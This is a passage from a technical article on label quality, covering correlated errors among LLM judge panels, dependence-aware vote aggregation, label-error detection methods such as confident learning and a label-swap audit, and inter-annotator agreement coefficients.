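The Marquis de Condorcet published the usual argument for majority voting in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its models had voted independently. He measured each model's transition matrix separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed, then simulated the votes by drawing each model's label independently from its own matrix.

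| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Independent votes (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

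On MNLI the panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 94% for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. The panel beat the best single model by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within noise, and was less accurate than the best single model on the other three tasks.

Shared mistakes also made unanimous labels less reliable. All nine models gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the models had made independent errors, about one in 5,000 unanimous labels would have been wrong instead of one in eleven. A team that sends only disputed items to human reviewers would miss these errors.

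Some of the apparent errors may come from doubtful gold labels. On 51 MNLI items all nine models disagreed with the human majority, and 36 of these were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the shortfall. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, which has clear-cut gold labels, had the lowest figure of the four. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

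Adding more models does not raise the number of effective votes much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three kinds of task as in Kohli's first three rows and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. On a separate test, in which the models labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, the figure was 1.68. The number also depends on what the panel is supposed to reproduce. When they compared the panel's whole distribution of labels with the human distribution, its error matched that of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

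The formula is also incomplete, because it uses only the correlations between pairs. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three LLMs that predicted share prices, shows mathematically that the accuracy of a majority of three also depends on how often all three are right together. For large panels, the chance that every model fails at once can be much higher than the pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted rate.

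Human annotators share mistakes too, though less often. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Two effective votes can nevertheless be enough for some purposes. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked LLMs what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. One LLM estimate was about as close to the group's real average as the mean of three to five members' own labels. Their analysis divides the average squared error into three parts:

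error = bias² + φV + (1 − φ)V/k

V is the variance of a single estimate around its average error, and φ is the correlation between estimates. Adding estimates shrinks only the last term. A single LLM did well because its bias and variance were both small, and asking it again brought only modest gains.

### Does mixing model families help?

Combining models from different companies, a common precaution, made little difference in Kohli's panel. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs joined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

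Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. Rearranging the definition of φ gives

share both wrong = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The rate at which two labelers make the same mistake is the sum of the overlap that independent labelers would have anyway and a term that depends on the correlation between their errors. Researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models, whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so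 replacing a weak labeler with a more accurate one may help more than replacing it with one from a different family.

Choosing individual models works better than choosing families. Li and colleagues formed panels of the five or seven most accurate models in their pool of 32, then replaced one or two members that duplicated the others with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made their errors more varied, but finding the right swap required gold labels.

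### Modelling the dependence

In the table above, Dawid–Skene did worse than majority vote on MNLI, beat it on one other task and tied or nearly tied on the rest. The three-labeler example suggests why Dawid–Skene can fail. It attributes all agreement to the labelers' accuracy, so it gives extra weight to models that make the same mistakes. Better accuracy estimates do not solve the problem. When Kohli weighted each model by its accuracy on gold labels, the panel reached 72.2%, only 0.2 points above majority vote.

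Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption and use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. Let vⱼ be 1 if labeler j votes "positive" and 0 otherwise. Within each true class, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ )

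Each h sets how readily one labeler votes "positive" for examples of that class. Each W is a coupling between two labelers, positive if they vote "positive" together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. If every W is zero, the labelers are conditionally independent and the model reduces to Dawid–Skene for two classes.

In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for both classes. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the fitted weights can allow for labelers that repeat one another. In the fuller version, the couplings differ between classes, so the amount of agreement is evidence about the true class. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every labeler votes "positive" half the time whatever the truth, so each one is useless on its own. But the labelers mostly agree on true positives and not on true negatives. With enough labelers,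 a rule based on how lopsided the vote is can classify nearly every example correctly, while a method that assumes independence learns nothing from the votes.

The extra flexibility requires more labelers. With K labelers, the fuller version has K(K + 1) + 1 unknowns, counting the prevalence, while the votes give 2^K − 1 independent frequencies. Three labelers give 13 unknowns and 7 frequencies, so the model cannot correct the estimates in the example at the start of this section. Five labelers give 31 of each, and six give 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies. Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns is necessary for a unique answer but does not guarantee one.

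Balasubramanian and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to fit the model on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. Their six labelers, all released in 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. For the three tasks, they judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct.

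| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The fuller Ising model gained 7 or 8 points over the weighted vote on every task. The effective-votes formula describes a plain average of votes, and a rule that also uses the pattern of agreement can do better than that. Kohli's argument that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about two therefore does not rule out such gains. But these gains are over other ways of combining votes, and in Kohli's experiments the best single model was usually more accurate than majority vote.

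The method's fitting procedure also has no guarantee. The proofs concern the best rule when the true parameters are known, but the procedure uses approximations that may produce the wrong parameters. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the results on a small labelled set. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) showed in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that modelling too many dependencies between labeling functions can cause substantial error, even when the chosen structure looks sensible. *CARE* (2026) instead models hidden factors, such as a text's length or formality, that influence all the labelers at once.

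### Why votes alone cannot settle the matter

All these methods restrict how labelers may depend on one another. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what happens without any restriction. Let p(u) be the observed frequency of vote pattern u, and let θ be the unknown prevalence of the positive class. If q₁ and q₀ are the frequencies of the patterns among true positives and true negatives, then

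p(u) = θq₁(u) + (1 − θ)q₀(u)

If q₁ = q₀ = p, the right side becomes θp(u) + (1 − θ)p(u) = p(u) for any θ. Any prevalence from 0 to 1 therefore fits the votes perfectly, no matter how many labelers there are or how strongly they agree.

In this solution the labelers respond to something unrelated to the truth. For example, several spam filters might flag messages that contain a link, in a mailbox where links are equally common in spam and other mail. Their votes would agree closely but contain no information about how much spam there is.

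Assuming conditional independence rules out a solution in which the labelers ignore the truth, because such labelers would agree only as often as expected by chance. The Ising model does not always rule it out. In the three-labeler example, couplings between the labelers can reproduce every vote frequency without any true label.

Assuming that true positives receive at least as many positive votes as true negatives doesn't help, because the two are equal in the solution. More data doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that any valid 95% confidence interval for the prevalence, if it uses only the votes and allows for arbitrary dependence, must on average cover at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1.

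Logical relations between items can still expose some shared errors without gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error. Among the claims that two models accepted, up to 37% were false, and this check alone established that at least 11% were. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. It therefore gives a minimum for shared errors, which may be far below the real number.

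### What outside calibration buys

Even a rough measurement of a labeler's accuracy makes the prevalence much easier to bound. Suppose we know only that the spam rule's sensitivity is at least 75% and its specificity is at least 95%. The rule marked 190 of the 1,000 messages (19%) as spam.

- Since the rule catches at least 75% of spam, 0.19 ≥ 0.75θ, so the prevalence is at most 25.3%.
- Since it wrongly marks at most 5% of other messages, 0.19 ≤ θ + 0.05(1 − θ), so the prevalence is at least 14.7%.

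The true prevalence is 20%. This calculation needs only one labeler and makes no assumption about independence. The same facts cap the rule's noise rate at 9%. It reaches that level only if sensitivity and specificity are both at their minimum, as they are for this rule. In general, with a flagged share w, a minimum sensitivity a and a minimum specificity b, Chen and colleagues' bounds are

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

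with the lower bound set to 0 if it is negative and the upper bound to 1 if it is larger.

These bounds depend on accurate calibration, which requires some human checking. If spammers switch to images and the rule's sensitivity falls to 40%, the upper bound of 25.3% no longer holds, and this can't be detected from a single rule's votes. Several calibrated labelers each give their own interval, and if those intervals don't overlap and there are enough examples to rule out sampling error, at least one calibration must be wrong.

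Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 texts, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. The labelers were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all from 2023. Using each model's measured sensitivity and specificity, they bounded the share of toxic texts between 50% and 71%. When they replaced the measurements with cautious lower limits to allow for sampling error, the range widened to 47–74%.

GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, determined both ends of the range, so adding the other two did not narrow it. The range also depended on whether the researchers knew which model each vote came from. When they used only the number of positive votes per text, it was 35% to 73%. For a further 28,194 texts, only those counts were available, and the range was 55% to 100%.

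## Can a trained model find and count the wrong labels?

A model trained on the labels learns which features usually go with each label, so a label that clashes with an example's features stands out. The agreement methods use only the labelers' votes, but this method also uses the example's content and works with a single labeler.

### Why disagreement is evidence of an error

Suppose a careless person labels the 1,000 messages and makes as many mistakes as the spam rule (50 misses and 40 false alarms), but at random. The spam includes 40 nearly identical lottery offers, and the person labels 30 of them "spam" and 10 "not spam". Nothing in the text separates the 10 from the 30, so a model that minimises its average loss gives all 40 a 75% probability of being spam. The usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the label, so the loss is 0.29 for the right labels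 and 1.39 for the wrong ones.

A high loss can also mean that the label is right and the model is wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. After two epochs (passes through the training data) on correct labels, the model's prediction still differed from the label for 8.8% of the photographs. Counting every disagreement as a label error would have wrongly included all of these.

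### Why the signal fades

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this *memorisation*. Early in training, the network learns patterns that many examples share, because these reduce the average loss the most. Later it uses details of single examples, such as the phone number in one lottery message, to fit the labels that the shared patterns do not explain.

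Li and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They knew which labels were wrong, so they could compare the share of wrong labels with the share of labels that the model's predictions contradicted.

| Labels | Truly wrong | Contradicted after 2 epochs | Contradicted after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, fewest errors | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
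| Human, most errors | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Artificial random errors | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two epochs, disagreement was a good estimate of the noise rate. After 40, disagreement was almost the same for a data set with 39% wrong labels as for a clean one. Detection methods therefore either judge each label with a model that never trained on it, or record the model's predictions before it memorises the errors.

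### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, keeps each label away from the model that judges it. Pickler and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Divide the data into parts, for example four. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat until every example has *out-of-sample* probabilities, meaning that they come from a model that did not train on that example.
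2. For each class, set a threshold equal to the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability exceeds their threshold. The most probable of them is the example's confident label. An example with no such class drops out of the count.
4. Count the examples for every combination of given label i and confident label j, which gives a table C.
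5. Scale each row of C so that its total matches the number of examples nᵢ that carry label i, and divide by the total number of examples N:

Q̂ᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ) × nᵢ / N

Q̂ estimates how often each given label occurs together with each true label. The sum of the entries where the two labels differ is the estimated noise rate.

Suppose the careless person's labels produce thresholds of 0.65 for spam and 0.90 for other mail. A message with a 70% probability of being spam then counts as spam, whatever the person called it. A message with a 40% probability reaches neither threshold, so the method does not count it. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be less sure about some classes than others, and a single cut-off would miscount them. Suppose the counts are:

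| | Confidently spam | Confidently not spam | Row total | Labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled spam | 120 | 30 | 150 | 190 |
| Labelled not spam | 40 | 680 | 720 | 810 |

Scaling the first row to 190 gives 152 and 38, and scaling the second to 810 gives 45 and 765. The estimate is 38 false alarms and 45 missed spam messages, a noise rate of 8.3%. The true numbers are 40 and 50, a noise rate of 9%.

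One version of the method flags the 38 "spam" labels and the 45 "not spam" labels to which the models gave the lowest probabilities. Another ranks examples by the gap between the probabilities of two classes, which flags the same labels when there are only two classes. The simplest version doesn't use the table and flags every label that differs from the most probable class.

### Scores from the training run

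Confident learning requires several extra training runs. Other methods need only the ordinary run, but they save the model's predictions after each epoch. Suppose the model's probability for a correct label over five epochs is 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, and for a wrong label 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.98. The probabilities are nearly equal after the last epoch, but their averages, 0.89 and 0.45, still differ clearly because the model fitted the wrong label late.

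The loss depends only on the probability of the given label. The *logit margin* also considers the alternatives. A network gives each class a raw score z, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For an example with label y, the margin is

margin = (highest z among the other classes) − z for class y

It is positive when some other class scores higher than the label.

The loss and the margin can rank the same labels differently. Suppose a model gives a blurry photograph of a cat, correctly labelled "cat", a 28% probability of being a cat and 8% for each of nine other classes. It gives a clear photograph of a dog, wrongly labelled "cat", 45% for cat and 50% for dog. The loss is 1.27 for the cat and 0.80 for the dog, so it ranks the correct label as more suspicious. The margin, computed from the logarithms of the probabilities, is −1.25 for the cat and +0.11 for the dog,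 so it ranks the wrong label as more suspicious.

### Comparing the detectors

Pickler and colleagues observe that most detectors combine three choices, and they use these as a taxonomy:

- *Gathering*: the predictions for an example come either from a model that trained on it (in-sample) or from one that did not (out-of-sample).
- *Disagreement measure*: the method scores the mismatch between prediction and label, for instance with the loss, the logit margin, or a simple yes or no.
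- *Aggregation*: the method uses the last epoch only, averages the scores over all epochs, or averages the probabilities first and then computes one score.

Sorting existing methods this way exposed combinations that nobody had tried, and the team tested eight of them. The benchmark has 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data.

For a fair comparison, each method flags as many labels as are wrong. If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, each method flags its 10,000 most suspicious labels. The metric is the share of wrong labels that a method misses. A perfect method would miss none, and flagging at random would miss 80% in this example. The table shows the results for three methods on five of the image settings.

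| Data set | Noise rate | Loss, last epoch | Confident learning | Margin, averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial errors | 20% | 13.3% | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, artificial errors | 20% | 49.3% | 63.1% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 40% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M (clothing photographs) | 38% | 32.3% | 38.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N (food photographs) | 19% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

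The artificial errors in the first two rows always turn a class into one particular other class. The margin method's advantage is largest there, because the true class is the label's only strong competitor. The column shows the version of confident learning that fixes a number of flags for each class. When Pickler and colleagues instead let confident learning determine how many labels to flag and gave the margin method the same number, the margin method still missed fewer errors.

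They recommend the margin of averaged probabilities as a default because it usually came near the top and no method was best everywhere. On heart-monitor data, however, it missed 31% of the errors, while a method that clusters the training records missed 21%.

Out-of-sample predictions did not reliably help, although they are the main protection against memorisation. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each model had less data to learn from, and because scores from separately trained models may not be comparable. They also stopped training when accuracy on a validation set peaked, which was usually before the models had memorised much. On three of the tabular data sets, where the models had memorised many errors, out-of-sample predictions did help methods that use a single epoch.

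Fixing the number of flags requires knowing the noise rate, which is usually one of the things the user wants to find out. A user who flags 20% of the labels when only 10% are wrong will check at least as many correct labels as wrong ones. Because the number of flags is always right, the benchmark tests how well a method finds errors, not how well it counts them. It also assumes that a specialist corrects every flagged label perfectly, and it includes no text data.

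### A signal that survives memorisation

A buyer who receives a model and its training data may not have the saved predictions or the means to retrain the model. Li and colleagues designed the *label-swap audit* for this case. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to each model parameter that would reduce that loss fastest.

If p is the probability that the model gives to label y, the gradient equals −(1 − p) times a pattern that depends on the example and the label. Memorising the label pushes p towards 1, so the gradient shrinks almost to nothing. Li and colleagues remove this effect by ignoring the signs and dividing by the total:

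q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ|g(y)|

Here g(y) is the gradient under label y, and the sum runs over all the parameters the audit examines. The factor 1 − p cancels, so the result, called the gradient allocation, shows how the gradient is distributed across those parameters but not how large it is.

The audit then takes four steps:

1. Compute the allocation of every example under its given label, and the average allocation of each class.
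2. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation.
3. Compute the example's allocation again, as if it carried that class's label.
4. Flag the example if its new allocation fits the new class better than its old allocation fits the given one.

"Fit" here means similarity to the average for the label's class minus the highest similarity to any other class. This works because an allocation depends on both the image's content and its label. For a cat labelled "dog", the part from the content does not match the dogs, and the part from the label does not match the cats. Changing the label to "cat" makes both parts match the cats.

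Li and colleagues tested the audit on the set of human labels for CIFAR-10 with the most errors, after the model had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The audit's AUC was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss and two scores that shrink along with it. Checking 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor.

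Deleting the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images by 11.5 points on average over 22 settings. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed it by less than two points.

It is less clear whether a network's internal features retain similar information about the true class. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) reports that they do. When 10% of the labels in a set of film reviews were changed at random, the network's last layer of features placed a mislabelled review closer to its true class than to the other. The method compares each example with its nearest neighbours in a small auxiliary set and flags the example if few of those neighbours share its label.

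Li and colleagues found the opposite in images. After 40 epochs, the true class was the nearest class other than the given one for at most 8% of wrong labels. Dang and colleagues suggest that the trace remains when the noise rate is only 5% to 10%. But when the noise rate was 8.3% in Li and colleagues' experiments, a vote among neighbours estimated it at 9.0% after two epochs and 0.9% after 40. Training length therefore seems to matter more than the noise rate, at least for images.

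### From finding errors to counting them

The simplest estimate of the noise rate is the share of labels that a method flags, which Li and colleagues call its reading. Let ρ be the true noise rate, R the *recall* (the share of wrong labels that the method flags) and P the precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong). Among N labels, the method correctly flags RρN. Dividing by P gives the total number of flags, including the mistaken ones, so

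reading = ρR/P

The reading is right whenever recall (R) equals precision (P), even if both are low, and it is too low when precision is higher than recall. For the worst human labels of CIFAR-10, ρ was 39.4%, recall 72% and precision 97%, which gives a reading of about 29%.

The table compares readings from confident learning and the label-swap audit on the same images, with the precision of the flags in brackets.

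| Labels | Truly wrong | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, correct | 0% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one random person per image | 5.2% | 4.1% (83%) | 1.4% (89%) |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4% | 34.3% (93%) | 28.9% (97%) |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 34.7% (84%) | 19.2% (96%) |
| Food-101N, labels from the web | 19.2% | 19.8% (46%) | 13.1% (74%) |

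Confident learning's estimate is closest in the last row, where it is off by less than a point, but only because its missed errors and false alarms happened to cancel. More than half of its flags there were mistaken, and by the identity above it found only about 48% of the wrong labels. Without gold labels, a user could not tell this result from that of an accurate detector.

The label-swap audit estimates the number of wrong labels less accurately, but more of the labels it flags are actually wrong. For one network on CIFAR-10, its estimates were 54% to 96% of the true error rate after memorisation, and at least 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Li and colleagues therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound. A team that would reject any data set with more than 10% errors can safely reject one with an estimate of 25%, but an estimate of 5% is not enough to justify accepting a data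 set.

The bound holds only once the model has fitted its labels. After two epochs on Food-101N, the audit gave a figure of 36.1% when 19.2% of the labels were wrong, because it also flagged correct labels that the model had not yet learned. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the model has fitted its labels by counting how many of them it predicts.

On text, the bound is valid but too low to be useful. In tests of three language models on tasks such as news topics and film reviews, with 37% to 40% of the labels wrong, the average AUC was 0.72 and the bound was between 1% and 12% in eight of the nine settings. A bound of 1% on text is therefore not evidence that the labels are clean.

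### Errors that a model can learn

All these methods depend on wrong labels breaking a pattern. The spam rule's errors follow a pattern, so a network that reads the text can learn the rule's phrases and reproduce its labels almost exactly, including the 40 false alarms and 50 misses. These wrong labels then have low loss from early in training, and their margins favour the given label. Out-of-sample predictions do not help, because the same phrases separate the labels in every part of the data. Confident learning estimated a noise rate of 8.3% for the careless person, but it would estimate a rate near zero for the rule, which made just as many mistakes.

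The trained model is in effect a second labeler that learned from the first. The two labelers' mistakes are independent only if the first labeler's errors cannot be predicted from the model's inputs. The dependence is weaker if the labeling rule is hard to learn or other features contradict it. For example, early in training the model may still classify a colleague's message containing a flagged phrase as ordinary mail. Removing the rule's phrases from the model's inputs, or training it on the sender and time of day instead, would also make the rule harder to reproduce.

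Li and colleagues found that recall falls as errors become more plausible. They used photographs of 1,000 species and changed 40% of the labels. The audit found 97% of the errors when each changed label named a random species, but 49% when the changed labels for each species always named the same related species. Related species look alike, so a photograph fits the wrong label nearly as well as the right one.

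Human errors show the same effect. Of the wrong human labels on CIFAR-100, 35% named a class from the same group as the true one, such as one kind of tree for another. The audit found 28% of these errors but 54% of the rest. On CIFAR-10 images that people often disagreed about, it found 11% to 18% of the errors, compared with 39% on clearer images.

Errors from a rule could be even harder to find. In the species experiment, a random 40% of the photographs received the wrong name, so nothing in a photograph showed whether its label had changed. A rule's errors depend entirely on the content it labels. Errors from LLM annotators are probably between the two, because some depend on the content and others vary from run to run. Li and colleagues tested human, web and artificial errors, but not labels from labeling functions or LLM annotators.

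The pattern also fails if most of the labels in a class are wrong, because the model then learns the mislabelled examples as typical of the class. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance on a Clothing1M class with 149 right labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

### Using LLMs to find label errors

An LLM that has not trained on the labels has not learned errors from them, so it can act as a more independent check. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used four LLMs from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four prompts each. For each example, it averaged the class probabilities from all 16 combinations and compared the most probable class with the existing label.

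The data were 160 examples from each of four public benchmarks that record whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers then rechecked every example on which the ensemble and the label differed, without seeing either answer.

| Data set | Ensemble differed from label | Label was wrong | Minimum for the whole data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
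| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the small samples. In one dialogue example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. The existing label wrongly marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

The label was wrong in only about 46% of the disputed cases, so the ensemble's answer is not safe to accept automatically. The ensemble's average probability helps identify which labels are wrong. When it assigned its answer a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

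The experts' verdicts were uncertain, as they agreed with each other on 76% of the examples at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. They also didn't recheck examples on which the ensemble agreed with the existing label. Any errors in those examples were missed, so the error rates in the table are probably too low.

This design also favours the LLMs when they are evaluated on the corrected labels. With only two classes, every correction changes a label to the ensemble's answer, so the ensemble's measured accuracy can only rise. Nahum and colleagues report that GPT-4's AUC on the task itself rose from 0.81 with the original labels to 0.93 with the corrected ones. Some of that gain is real, but checking the undisputed examples might have reduced it.

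A second test avoids the problem. Both experts and crowd workers had already rated all 1,600 machine-written summaries in a public data set on a five-point scale. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd ratings as the labels to check and examined the cases where the LLMs' rating differed from the crowd's by more than one point. The higher the LLMs' average probability, the more often their rating was closer than the crowd's to the experts' rating.

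In these tests, people wrote or chose the labels. If an LLM annotator wrote them, the ensemble is likely to make some of the same mistakes, as the models in Kohli's panel did, and will not flag those labels. LLMs may also have seen a public data set during training. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the labels would tend to repeat their errors, so the method would find too few.

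### Checking an LLM against a smaller model

Small models can also check an LLM's labels if they learn from another source. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025) compared LLM annotators with a "student", a small language model that never trains on the LLM's labels. People first label 5% of the texts. The student turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For each remaining text, it finds the five most similar human-labelled texts in each class and chooses the class with the highest average similarity.

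The LLM labels each text twice, once without the student's answer in the prompt and once with it. A text counts as consistent if both of the LLM's labels match the student's. The CAI ratio is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones. If 600 of 1,000 texts are consistent, the ratio is 1.5.

Across ten data sets, the correlation between the ratio and the LLM's accuracy was 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o mini, 0.81 for Llama 8B and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is evidence that the ratio separates easy tasks from hard ones for a given LLM. The ratio does not estimate the noise rate, because a ratio of 1.5 can correspond to different accuracies on different tasks.

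The evidence that it can choose between LLMs is weaker. The LLM with the highest ratio was also the most accurate on six of the ten data sets, and on the other four it was between 0.2 and 7.8 points less accurate than the best LLM. But Gemini had the highest ratio on all ten, so always choosing Gemini would have given the same result.

The student's human labels, which cover 5% of the texts, could also measure the LLM's accuracy directly, without a student. With 10,000 texts, that is 500 labels. If those texts were chosen at random and the LLM matched 75% of the human labels, they would give its accuracy to within about four percentage points. The student is more useful for finding individual errors, since the LLMs were considerably more accurate on consistent texts than on inconsistent ones.

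## What does inter-annotator agreement measure?

Data set makers rarely report an estimated noise rate. They usually report *inter-annotator agreement*, which measures how often two or more labelers give the same item the same label. Computing it doesn't require gold labels or a trained model. A label model uses agreement to work out each labeler's accuracy, but a published agreement figure is a single number that readers often treat as an accuracy.

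### Five coefficients

Suppose two labelers each mark 50 of 1,000 messages as spam, and they both mark the same 20.

| | B: spam | B: not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spam | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: not spam | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label, here (20 + 920) / 1,000 = 94%. Some of this is luck. As Carletta (1996) points out in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, two labelers who each chose one class 95% of the time, at random, would still agree on 90.5% of the items. Chance-corrected coefficients therefore use the formula

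coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All of them are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level, and they differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) is for two labelers who both labelled every item. It estimates chance agreement from how often each labeler uses each class. In the table, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37.

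*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two labelers, provided every item has the same number of labels. For each item, it calculates the share of labeler pairs that agree. If two of three labelers call a message spam, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the message scores 1/3. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled class shares of all the labelers. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend pooling for testing whether other labelers could reproduce the labels. Cohen's kappa penalizes disagreement less when one labeler uses a class more often than the other. The choice between them rarely makes much difference. In one of their examples, with 70% agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled version is 0.341.

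*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For plain categories it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, but it also works when labels are missing, so it suits labeling functions that abstain. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes it as the standard measure because it covers so many cases.

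*Gwet's AC1* assumes that labelers guess on only some items, and that they guess less when one class dominates. For two classes, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items marked positive. In the table this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.93.

| Coefficient | When it applies | Chance agreement | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two labelers | Ignored | 0.94 |
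| Cohen's kappa | Two labelers, no missing labels | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several labelers, equal number of labels per item | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labelers, missing labels, ordered or numerical scales | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any number of labelers, very unequal classes | 0.095 | 0.93 |

### Why kappa and AC1 diverge

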